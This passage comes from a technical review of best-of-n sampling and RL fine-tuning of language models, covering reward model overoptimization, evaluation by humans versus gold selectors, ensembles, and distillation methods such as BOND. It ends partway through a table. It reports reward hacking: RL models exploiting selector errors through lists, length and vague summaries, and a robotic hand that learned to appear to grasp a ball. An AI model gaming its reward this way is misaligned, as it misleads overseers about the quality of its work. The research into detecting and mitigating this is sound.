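- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more pages, and the selector could judge what each attempt had found after the fact.
- Most of the selector's training data came from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so it may have been easier for RL to exploit.
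- RL has many settings to tune, while best-of-n has almost none.

The second reason is specific to tasks like browsing, where attempts may differ in whether they find a good source. When OpenAI later discussed the result, it also pointed to the number of websites visited, and added that even best-of-4 had given people noticeably better answers. The third reason concerns this selector, and comparisons of the RL model's own answers might have reduced the problem.

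Two things could explain why combining the methods added so little. Both methods optimized the same selector's scores, so selecting among the RL model's answers further optimized scores that RL had already raised and perhaps distorted. RL also made the model's answers less varied. If 64 attempts follow similar searches and reach similar conclusions, selecting the best one adds little.

The size of RL's gain also depended on how well the team had tuned the imitation model. Adjusting how long that model trained and how randomly it sampled closed much of the gap the team had originally seen between it and the RL model.

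### Why 98% became 68%

The selector ranks the winner of best-of-64 above a single fresh sample 98.5% of the time, which follows from the formula n/(n+1). People preferred the winner 68% of the time. Much of this 30-point gap would exist even with a very good selector, so the gap is not a good measure of the selector's mistakes.

The first figure counts every win equally, however narrow. The selector's scores can also be used to predict how often people will agree with its choice, which gives a lower figure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 98.5% win rate among human raters would require a lead of about 4.2 points, while 68% corresponds to a lead of about 0.75. *WebGPT*'s second selector, which served as a judge, predicted human preference well for n up to 64. The team expected it to overestimate that preference at much larger n.

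Human judgments are also noisy. Labelers in the project agreed with one another 73% of the time. If each labeler independently picked the truly better answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability would have to be about 84%, because two labelers would then agree 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time. Even a perfect selector would then win only about 83% of comparisons at n = 64.

On the same assumption, a 68% win rate means that the selected answer was truly better than a random one about 77% of the time. A perfect selector would reach 75% with only three samples. The 77% figure is a rough estimate, since real labelers agree more often when one answer is clearly better than the other.

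The gap confirms that a selector's evaluation of its own choices can't replace a human win rate. But we can't determine from the gap how much of the shortfall comes from selector errors, noisy raters, or pairs of nearly equal quality. It also doesn't show that 64 samples were too many. People would have to judge the results at several values of n to detect any decline.

### Chat assistants

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, collected about 6,000 crowdworker comparisons between general-purpose assistants with different model sizes and prompts. The study established the rating method that Anthropic used a few months later for best-of-n and RL fine-tuning, though it tested neither. At each turn of an open-ended conversation, a worker saw two replies, one from each model, and picked the better one before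 continuing. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this method to best-of-n sampling with n set to 1, 4, 16 and 64. The model that wrote the responses and the selector each had 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers rated the assistant as clearly more helpful at higher values of n, and their ratings showed no sign of a decline by n = 64.

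With best-of-n, the selector can't choose a reply until all the candidates are complete, while an ordinary model can show its words as it writes them. The researchers hid both replies until both were ready so that workers could not tell the models apart by speed.

In a comparison that Bai and colleagues called very rough, their best RL models seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better. This is weaker evidence than *WebGPT*'s. The best-of-n tests came from an earlier stage of the project, with different data and settings, so the Elo scores are not directly comparable. The RL models also had the benefit of a selector trained on later data.

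That later data may help explain why RL compared better with best-of-n at Anthropic than in *WebGPT*. Bai and colleagues retrained their selectors and RL models about once a week for five weeks, each time adding crowdworkers' comparisons of the latest models' replies. This meant the selector could learn about the kind of text that RL was producing. Best-of-n, most often with n = 16, also helped to build the dataset by supplying better replies for workers to compare than the original model could write alone.

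To test the value of the new data, the researchers trained two RL models with identical settings and equal numbers of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original model, best-of-n and the RL models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This supports the *WebGPT* team's suspicion that RL performs worse when the selector is trained on too little of the RL model's output. The experiment did not compare either model with best-of-n.

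Even with the newer data, the selector overestimated how much RL had improved the assistant. Its scores during training predicted much higher Elo ratings than the crowdworkers gave. Much of the error arose because the model wrote a single reply to an existing conversation during training, but in the test it had also helped write the earlier turns. When the selector scored the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human ratings. Some overestimation remained, as one would expect if RL had exploited errors in the selector.

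### Newer studies with cheaper judges

Studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people rated best-of-n against fine-tuning are hard to find, though some may exist. Recent papers on selectors often use a model, an existing dataset or an automatic measure instead of new human ratings. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a language model to judge summaries, with a prompt adapted from Stiennon and colleagues. It uses another prompt to have the model predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote.

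*PaTaRM* (2025) tested a new kind of selector with best-of-8, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The new selector had a win rate 5.33% higher than an ordinary selector trained on matching data when both chose among a small model's answers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) used best-of-4 and checked the selectors' choices against UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. The selector trained with its best method chose the top answer 2.22 percentage points more often than the one trained with the simplest method. Measuring differences this small with human judges would be expensive.

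The choice of judge can affect what counts as overoptimization. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ran best-of-n with up to 64 samples on nine datasets of personal writing and measured the results by ROUGE-L. With one general-purpose selector, the score on scholarly writing fell by 0.038 between n = 1 and n = 64, while with a selector trained for personalization, scores rose with n on every dataset. ROUGE-L may be a reasonable measure when the aim is to write what a particular person would have written, but it is a poor substitute for readers' preferences in general. When Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their labelers' choices, the two agreed about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries and only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on those from the RL model.

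### Cost, sample size and blind spots

Human ratings can reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the selector's scores, as they did when Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty. They can also show whether a gain is large enough for readers to notice. But the number of comparisons needed grows quickly as the gain gets smaller. To separate win rates of 68% and 58% by two standard errors, researchers need about 185 independent comparisons for each model. At *WebGPT*'s ten minutes per comparison, that takes about 60 hours. A two-point difference would take 25 times as long, or about 1,500 hours. *WebGPT* does not state how many comparisons it used to calculate its two win rates.

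More labelers per comparison would reduce the noise. In the Reddit project, replacing one labeler's verdict with the majority verdict of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one verdict per pair, because this let them cover more pairs on a fixed budget.

A large number of comparisons can also come from very few people. Five contractors supplied about half of *WebGPT*'s data, and roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data early in Anthropic's project. Such a study can measure those people's preferences precisely but provide little evidence about other users. The *WebGPT* team checked one of its results with less specialized judges by hiring new contractors, giving them only brief instructions and removing the references from the model's answers. These contractors preferred the best-of-64 answer to the highest-voted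 Reddit answer 69% of the time.

Studies also differ in how they treat close calls. *WebGPT* counted a tie as half a win, while Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons where the worker was unsure. Discarding close calls moves a win rate away from 50%, so the same difference in quality can look larger in one study than in another.

As models improve, their answers become harder to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 71% of the time when both summaries came from the larger supervised model, but only about 60% of the time when both came from the larger RL model. In Askell and colleagues' tests, Elo scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the result on the raters' limited training and incentive to finish quickly.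 Current models are far stronger, so casual raters would probably miss even more of the differences between them.

Raters can also consistently prefer the wrong answer, and collecting more comparisons does not correct that. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. In *WebGPT*, labelers judged whether the references supported an answer, without doing their own research. *WebGPT* warns that this rewards a model for choosing references that look convincing, even when they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A selector trained on such judgments learns the same preference, and both best-of-n and RL then strengthen it. If the same raters judge the final model, they will rate it as an improvement.

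## Experiments in which a larger model stood in for the human judge

To find the point where optimization starts to lower quality, researchers have to measure quality at many values of n or many stages of RL training, and repeat this for other selectors. Paying people to judge all these outputs would cost too much, so most of the detailed evidence on overoptimization comes from experiments with a gold selector, a large selector whose scores the researchers treat as true quality.

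Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out the design:

1. Choose a large selector trained on human comparisons as the gold selector.
2. Draw pairs of completions from the base model, and label whichever has the higher gold score as preferred.
3. Train a smaller selector on these labels, as if people had supplied them.
4. Optimize against the smaller selector with best-of-n or RL.
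5. Score the resulting completions with the gold selector.

When overoptimization occurs, the larger model's score (the gold score) falls while the smaller selector's score is still rising. Using a model as the judge also saves human time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the same design with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours. At *WebGPT*'s ten minutes per comparison, people would need about two million hours to make as many judgments.

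### Quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues used a gold selector with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The learned selectors had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the base model in most runs had 1.2 billion. The researchers labeled 100,000 pairs of completions with the gold selector and kept 10,000 of them for testing. They ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000. For RL, they used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They set the base model's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

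With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned selector's score kept rising. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter selector, best-of-10 returned "A sponge" and best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The learned selector scored the tornado answer at 0.90 and the sponge answer at 0.23, while the gold selector scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. Scores on a single question change erratically as n grows, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

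To describe the curves, the researchers measured distance from the base model as d = √KL. The gain in gold score is then

d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n, and

d · (α − β · log d) for RL.

The coefficients α and β differ by method and learned selector. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the selector's errors cancel the improvement. The RL formula is not reliable very close to the base model, where it gives an infinite slope.

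Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using only values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats from the base model), and it predicted the new results well when they tested it up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

### A worked peak

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d. Gao and colleagues plotted their coefficients without listing them, so this example uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for RL.

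Best-of-n then peaks at d = 1/0.4 = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 samples. RL peaks at d = e², or about 7.4, a divergence of about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48.

| KL, nats | Samples best-of-n needs | True gain, best-of-n | True gain, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
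| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | Out of reach | – | 1.48 |
| 150 | Out of reach | – | 1.21 |

The best-of-n curve is very flat near its peak. With these coefficients, using four times too many or too few samples loses less than 0.02 of the gain. A developer who wants the best quality therefore only needs to get n roughly right, and a smaller n takes much less compute.

### Two kinds of selector error

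Gao and colleagues used Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to interpret the two coefficients. Part of the problem is plain noise. Suppose the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

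If the variance of the noise is half the variance of quality, the figure is two-thirds of a point. This noise slows the improvement without reversing it, and the researchers see its effect in α.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of β, to completions unlike any in the selector's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the selector may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. β decreased smoothly as the selector got larger, which suggests that larger selectors score unfamiliar text more reliably. The models were too weak to manipulate a selector strategically, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves might not hold for models that could.

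The RL formula also gives a reason to retrain the selector during training, as Anthropic did weekly. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new selector, the predicted gain rises by β · d · log k. In the invented example, four stages would add about 2.05 to the RL peak of 1.48. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test it and expected it to fail for very short stages.

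### Selector size, data and base model size

Selectors of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data improved every selector, and larger selectors generally improved faster. Repeating the same data barely helped. Test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, while a selector trained once on 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

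Gao and colleagues suspected that two selectors with the same test loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues' results count against the idea. They trained five selectors on identical data, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that selectors of similar accuracy can lead to models of different quality.

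Gao and colleagues compared base models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained with DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate selector, get worse in a similar way when they move far from the base model.

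### Why KL is a poor yardstick across methods

RL took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of RL starts where the previous step ended, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

This doesn't mean that RL optimized the selector harder, because KL divergence measures every change in the model's output, including changes unrelated to quality. Suppose the base model begins its replies in 20 equally good ways, each equally often, and RL happens to settle on one of them. The divergence is then log 20, or about 3 nats, the same as for best-of-54, but the replies are no better. A harmful change can also produce little divergence. If a model starts to give a dangerous reply 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, and nothing else changes,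 the divergence is only about 0.04 nats.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL works well for tracking the amount of optimization within one method but should not be used to compare it between methods. When they plotted the gold score against the learned selector's score instead, best-of-n and RL looked much more alike. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that people judged the two about equally good at equal selector scores. In Gao and colleagues' plots, however, RL at first needed a higher selector score to reach the same gold score, and its gold score later peaked somewhat higher than best-of-n's.

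That higher peak is useful only to someone who can tell when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues could find the stopping point from the gold scores, but a developer has only the learned selector's scores.

A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score either. Training settled sooner with the penalty, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It also widened the gap between the learned and gold scores. The researchers had some evidence that this result was sensitive to the training settings.

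### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If the selector learns from M comparisons and the model may move at most K nats from the base model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

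The formula comes from a simplified model in which the quality of completions follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different completions and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all completions is relevant to a given prompt, the data can at most help pick the best of about 2pM candidates. That candidate's expected quality is at most σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average. The KL budget also limits the expected improvement to σ · √(2K), and the lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of these limits, even with noisy labels.

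The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold selector built on Llama 3.3, and learned selectors of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained selectors on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each selector.

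For the 0.6-billion-parameter selector, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) fit was nearly as good for the larger selectors, at 98.9% and 97.2%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller selectors.

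The evidence for the square root is weaker than for the logarithm. For the smallest selector, a line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the square root. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, over the range of the experiment. With the larger selectors and clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts, and some of the benefit of more data may come from more varied prompts.

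### What the formula implies for n

If the formula is right, each additional comparison helps less than the last. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 12%. The developer must also increase n to benefit, because otherwise K limits the improvement. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of what the selector has learned unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

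For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so n should grow about in proportion to M. If there are 100,000 comparisons and p is 0.001, for example, the limit from the data is log 201, or 5.3 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 540. With a million comparisons, the limit is 7.6 nats, or an n of about 5,400. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer can use the formula to estimate how to change n as the data grows, but has to find the first value by testing several values of n on new judgments. The reported fits concern the height of the peak, so they don't show whether the best n grows in this way.

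Aouad and colleagues also tested exponential tilting, the ideal form of RL fine-tuning, and the fits were almost identical to those for best-of-n. They applied the tilt by reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 responses, which limits the shift from the pool's original distribution to log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Training a model with RL can move it much further and find completions that no such pool contains. The researchers left tests with RL training and with human preferences for later work.

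### Ensembles of selectors

If selectors make different mistakes, one may score a completion too high when the others do not. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five selectors on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a constant times the variance, which penalizes disagreement. The table uses invented scores and a constant of 0.5.

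| Answer | The five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

One selector badly overrates answer B, so B wins when the selectors' scores are averaged, but A wins under both cautious rules.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold selector and a 1.4-billion-parameter base model. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With selectors of 44 million parameters and n at 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither of the cautious rules overoptimized, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

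The 75% figure overstates the benefit, because a percentage gain in score depends on where zero falls on the scale. In the same noisy-label runs, the ensembles' choices beat the single selectors' only about 58% of the time. With selectors of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was more than 72%. Ensembles of four or five selectors gave most of the benefit.

In RL, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it, with no noticeable loss of quality. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to have the same effect, and quality suffered considerably. The KL penalty therefore looks more useful here than Gao and colleagues found it, though mainly in combination with an ensemble.

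Scoring with an ensemble of selectors takes several times as much computation as scoring with one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble that needs less computation because its three output layers share one 1.3-billion-parameter model. In PPO runs judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold selector, this ensemble reached about the same quality as three separate selectors.

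### Mistakes that every selector shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) came to a less optimistic conclusion. They instead trained their selectors on real human comparisons and used a larger selector, trained on the same comparisons, only as the judge. Because selectors that share a pretrained model might share its blind spots, they also pretrained five versions of each selector from scratch and fine-tuned each version five times.

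All 25 selectors of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet two selectors with different pretraining chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single selector beat the base model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pretraining raised it to 90%.

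With RL, even the more varied ensembles failed in ways the researchers could see by reading the output. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. Every selector in the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalize.

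The researchers think an ensemble's members tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data, but RL can move the output so far from that data that they all make the same error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the same limit mathematically. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel out, and training converges to the model that is best according to their average score. Any bias in that average carries over to the resulting model.

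### Regularized best-of-n

Another remedy keeps a single selector but gives some credit to completions that are typical of the base model. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, choose the completion with the highest value of

selector score + β · (average similarity to the other completions in the pool).

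A separate model turns each completion into a vector, and the similarity of two completions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With β at zero, the method is ordinary best-of-n. With a very large β, it returns the most typical completion, regardless of the selector's scores. An answer that scores highest by exploiting an odd error in the selector is likely to be unusual, so its advantage shrinks.

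A KL penalty like the one used in RL works badly for single completions, because it reduces to the negative log of the completion's probability under the base model, which depends heavily on length and exact wording. For 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors, the penalty ranged from 627 to 5,870. It also treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as unrelated answers.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, compared several versions of best-of-n sampling with ordinary best-of-128. The gold selector was Eurus-RM-7B, and the learned selectors were publicly available models that were not trained on its labels. The table shows each learned selector's rank correlation with the gold selector and some of the win rates against best-of-128. The last column is for a simple rule that penalizes very short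 answers by subtracting β divided by the completion's length from the score.

| Prompts | Learned selector | Correlation with gold | Similarity | KL penalty | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SHP-Large | 0.09 | 62.2% | 46.9% | 54.8% |
| Harmlessness | SHP-XL | 0.14 | 57.1% | 40.4% | 54.2% |
| Harmlessness | OASST | 0.37 | 52.1% | 48.2% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | SHP-XL | 0.50 | 50.1% | 13.9% | 50.8% |
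| Helpfulness | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

The similarity rule helped a lot only when the selector was nearly useless, and with a good selector it gained almost nothing. With SHP-Large on the harmlessness prompts, a randomly chosen answer beat the best-of-128 winner 52.7% of the time, and the most typical answer beat it 57.4% of the time. Much of the 62.2% therefore comes from relying less on a bad selector. The KL penalty never beat ordinary best-of-n, and tuning always chose the smallest β available, 0.0001, which was the closest option to having no penalty.

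Ichihara and colleagues also tested versions that pick a completion at random from an optimized distribution. These versions are proven to do as well as possible against the worst selector errors within a certain set. The version with a KL penalty still won only between 1.4% and 42.3% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the real errors may have been larger than those covered by the proof.

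Like InferenceTimePessimism, regularized best-of-n adds a setting, β, that someone has to choose. Ichihara and colleagues chose it using 1,000 prompts with gold scores, though Jinnai and colleagues found that about ten were enough to get close to the best value. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also uses a small number of gold-scored samples to decide how far to trust the selector. In practice, those scores would have to come from people or from known correct answers. The same scores could be used to choose a smaller n, which is a simpler remedy, but the comparison with best-of-128 does not include it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts ideas from research on curiosity-driven exploration to create another pessimistic version of best-of-n for a single selector.

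### What a gold selector cannot reveal

A gold selector also makes mistakes, but this design treats its scores as correct. For the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The gold selector gave that sentence 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so the pothole sentence counts as an improvement on Gao and colleagues' graphs.

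The gold and learned selectors may also share errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and they listed correlation between selectors as a reason the results might not carry over to real use. If both selectors overrate long answers, making answers longer raises both scores even when people see no improvement. The experiment would then underestimate overoptimization and put the peak too late. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this when they added a second judge, a version of PaLM 2 that had not trained on the human comparisons. It detected more reward hacking in the RL models than the judge trained on the same data as the selectors.

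Label noise is another difference. Gao and colleagues' labels had none. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the label for an obvious choice was as likely to be wrong as the label for a close one, whereas people disagree mostly about close calls. Aouad and colleagues drew their noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which is more realistic in this respect. The amount of noise can determine whether overoptimization appears. Without noise, Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing it in best-of-n, even at n = 12,500.

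Some researchers have tried to check their results outside this design. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a selector on an existing preference dataset and compared models from different stages of RL by converting their win rates against one another into Elo scores. These scores don't depend on the gold selector's scale, but each comparison still requires a judge.

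Even a gold selector that perfectly reproduced human choices would repeat the raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold selector trained on that feedback would score the false grasp as a success.

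## Training experiments that build best-of-n into the model

For every question, best-of-64 generates 63 completions that the user never sees. A developer can instead train the model to write the kind of completion the selector would have chosen, and then draw only one sample per answer. The tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the computation for inference during training rather than for every input.

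### Training on the winners

The simplest way to do this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, usually in several rounds:

```
model = starting model
repeat for each round:
    winners = empty list
    for each prompt in a new batch:
        draw n completions from model
        score them with the selector
        add the prompt and its top completion to winners
    train model on winners with the supervised loss
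return model
```

Two early versions from 2023 are RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, and SuperHF. RAFT follows this recipe. SuperHF, which Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, introduced, takes a single training step on each batch of winners before it samples again, and adds a penalty. Its loss is

−log π(winner) + β · KL(π_base ‖ π).

The KL term reverses the argument order of the usual RL penalty. It averages over the base model's completions, so the new model incurs a large penalty if it stops producing them.

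When Mukobi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B without this penalty, the model reached the highest selector scores, but its answers to different questions became very similar. With β at 0.35, the model scored slightly lower, and its answers stayed almost as varied as before training.

When training started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA, single answers from both SuperHF and PPO scored higher than the study's best-of-16 baseline, and SuperHF scored highest. When training started from the plain pretrained model, only SuperHF brought a significant gain. PPO was also much harder to tune. In the researchers' search for good settings, only 15% of the PPO runs raised the score, compared with 85% of the SuperHF runs. With good settings, the two methods were about equally stable across 20 random seeds.

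Mukobi and colleagues trained one selector on half of the prompts in their comparison data and evaluated the results with a second selector trained on the other half. The two tended to score the same completion similarly, so the second was unlikely to reveal the first one's mistakes. GPT-4, a more independent judge, ranked the instruction-tuned SuperHF model first of eight, but ranked both PPO models and the other SuperHF model lower than their selector scores would have. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred a model trained to imitate the answers people had chosen in the comparison data over even the top-ranked SuperHF model.

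### What more rounds can add

A single round trains the model to imitate the distribution of best-of-n winners. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would match best-of-n sampling from the starting model but not outperform it.

The second round samples from the improved model, so its winners are better. Since the values of n multiply, three perfect rounds of best-of-16 would equal best-of-4,096 while drawing only 48 samples per training prompt. Each round also moves the model further from where it started. The distance would be about 7.3 nats after three perfect rounds and 12.9 after five, which is past the 10 nats at which Hilton and Gao expected true quality to start falling in typical RL fine-tuning.

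Selector errors also build up over repeated rounds. In the earlier example, the selector gave its top score to a worthless completion that the base model wrote once in 1,000 tries. If training reproduced best-of-16 perfectly, the model would write that completion 1.6% of the time after one round, 23% after two, and 98% after three. Real training is imperfect, which may slow this drift but adds another kind. If one round's winners happen to leave out a good style of answer, the next round starts from a model that writes it less often.

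### Two measures of distance from best-of-n

Distillation methods differ mainly in how they measure the gap between the model and best-of-n. Training on the completions that best-of-n selects minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), which averages over those completions. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the model's own completions.

Suppose best-of-n returns answers in two good styles equally often and a bad answer once in 10,000 tries. The table compares two imperfect copies of it.

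| Copy | Style A | Style B | Bad answers | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 99.89% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| Careless | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 |

One in ten of the careless copy's answers is bad, yet its forward divergence is very small. Best-of-n almost never returns a bad answer, so training on its chosen answers gives the model little direct evidence about which answers to avoid. The backward divergence is much larger for the careless copy, but it penalizes the loss of a good style far less than the forward divergence does.

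This may help explain why plain imitation of winners did poorly in two of the distillation studies. Gui and colleagues found that it improved only marginally on the starting model and attributed this to inefficient use of the data. Amini and colleagues could not get a good balance between selector score and KL with it.

### BOND: both divergences and a moving anchor

BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, is the method that Sessa and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. Its loss combines the two divergences:

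(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN).

This is called the Jeffreys divergence, and Sessa and colleagues usually set w to 0.5. They reduce the forward part by drawing n completions and training on the winner. They reduce the backward part by reinforcement learning, with the log of a completion's quantile as the reward. They estimate the quantile as the fraction of a few completions from the base model that score no higher. If 12 out of 16 score no higher, the estimate is 0.75 and the reward is log 0.75, or −0.29.

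The first experiment tested the loss on one-sentence summaries of news articles, with a T5 model as the writer and a selector that checked whether the article supported the summary. For targets of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16, the combined loss reduced both divergences. It also raised the average log quantile about as much as training on the backward divergence alone did, while training only on winners raised it less.

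Distilling best-of-n directly is difficult when n is large, because each winner takes n samples and any error in the estimated log quantile is multiplied by n − 1. The developer also has to choose n before training. BOND avoids these problems by distilling best-of-2 or best-of-4 from an anchor, a copy of the model that is updated during training. In the summary experiment, runs with a fixed target of best-of-4, 8 or 16 leveled off, sooner for smaller n. Runs with a moving anchor kept improving and scored about the same as the fixed runs at a given KL divergence.

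The version for larger models, J-BOND, needs only three completions per prompt, one from the model and two from the anchor:

1. Train the model on the better of the two anchor completions.
2. Give the model's own completion a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor completions, and 0 otherwise. Subtract a penalty for moving away from the anchor, and take a reinforcement-learning step.
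3. Optionally, add a further KL penalty that keeps the model near the anchor.
4. Move the anchor's weights a small part of the way towards the model's, for example 2%.

The value −log 16 is set so that the average reward matches the ideal reward for a completion of median quality. Such a completion loses to both anchor completions a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4. This equals log 0.5, the log quantile of a median completion.

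Sessa and colleagues used Gemma 7B to compare J-BOND with four runs of REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than PPO, each with a different strength of KL penalty. J-BOND reached a higher selector score at a given KL divergence than any of the four REINFORCE runs. They then used Gemini to compare answers from each method's best checkpoint with those of other companies' models, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

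| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
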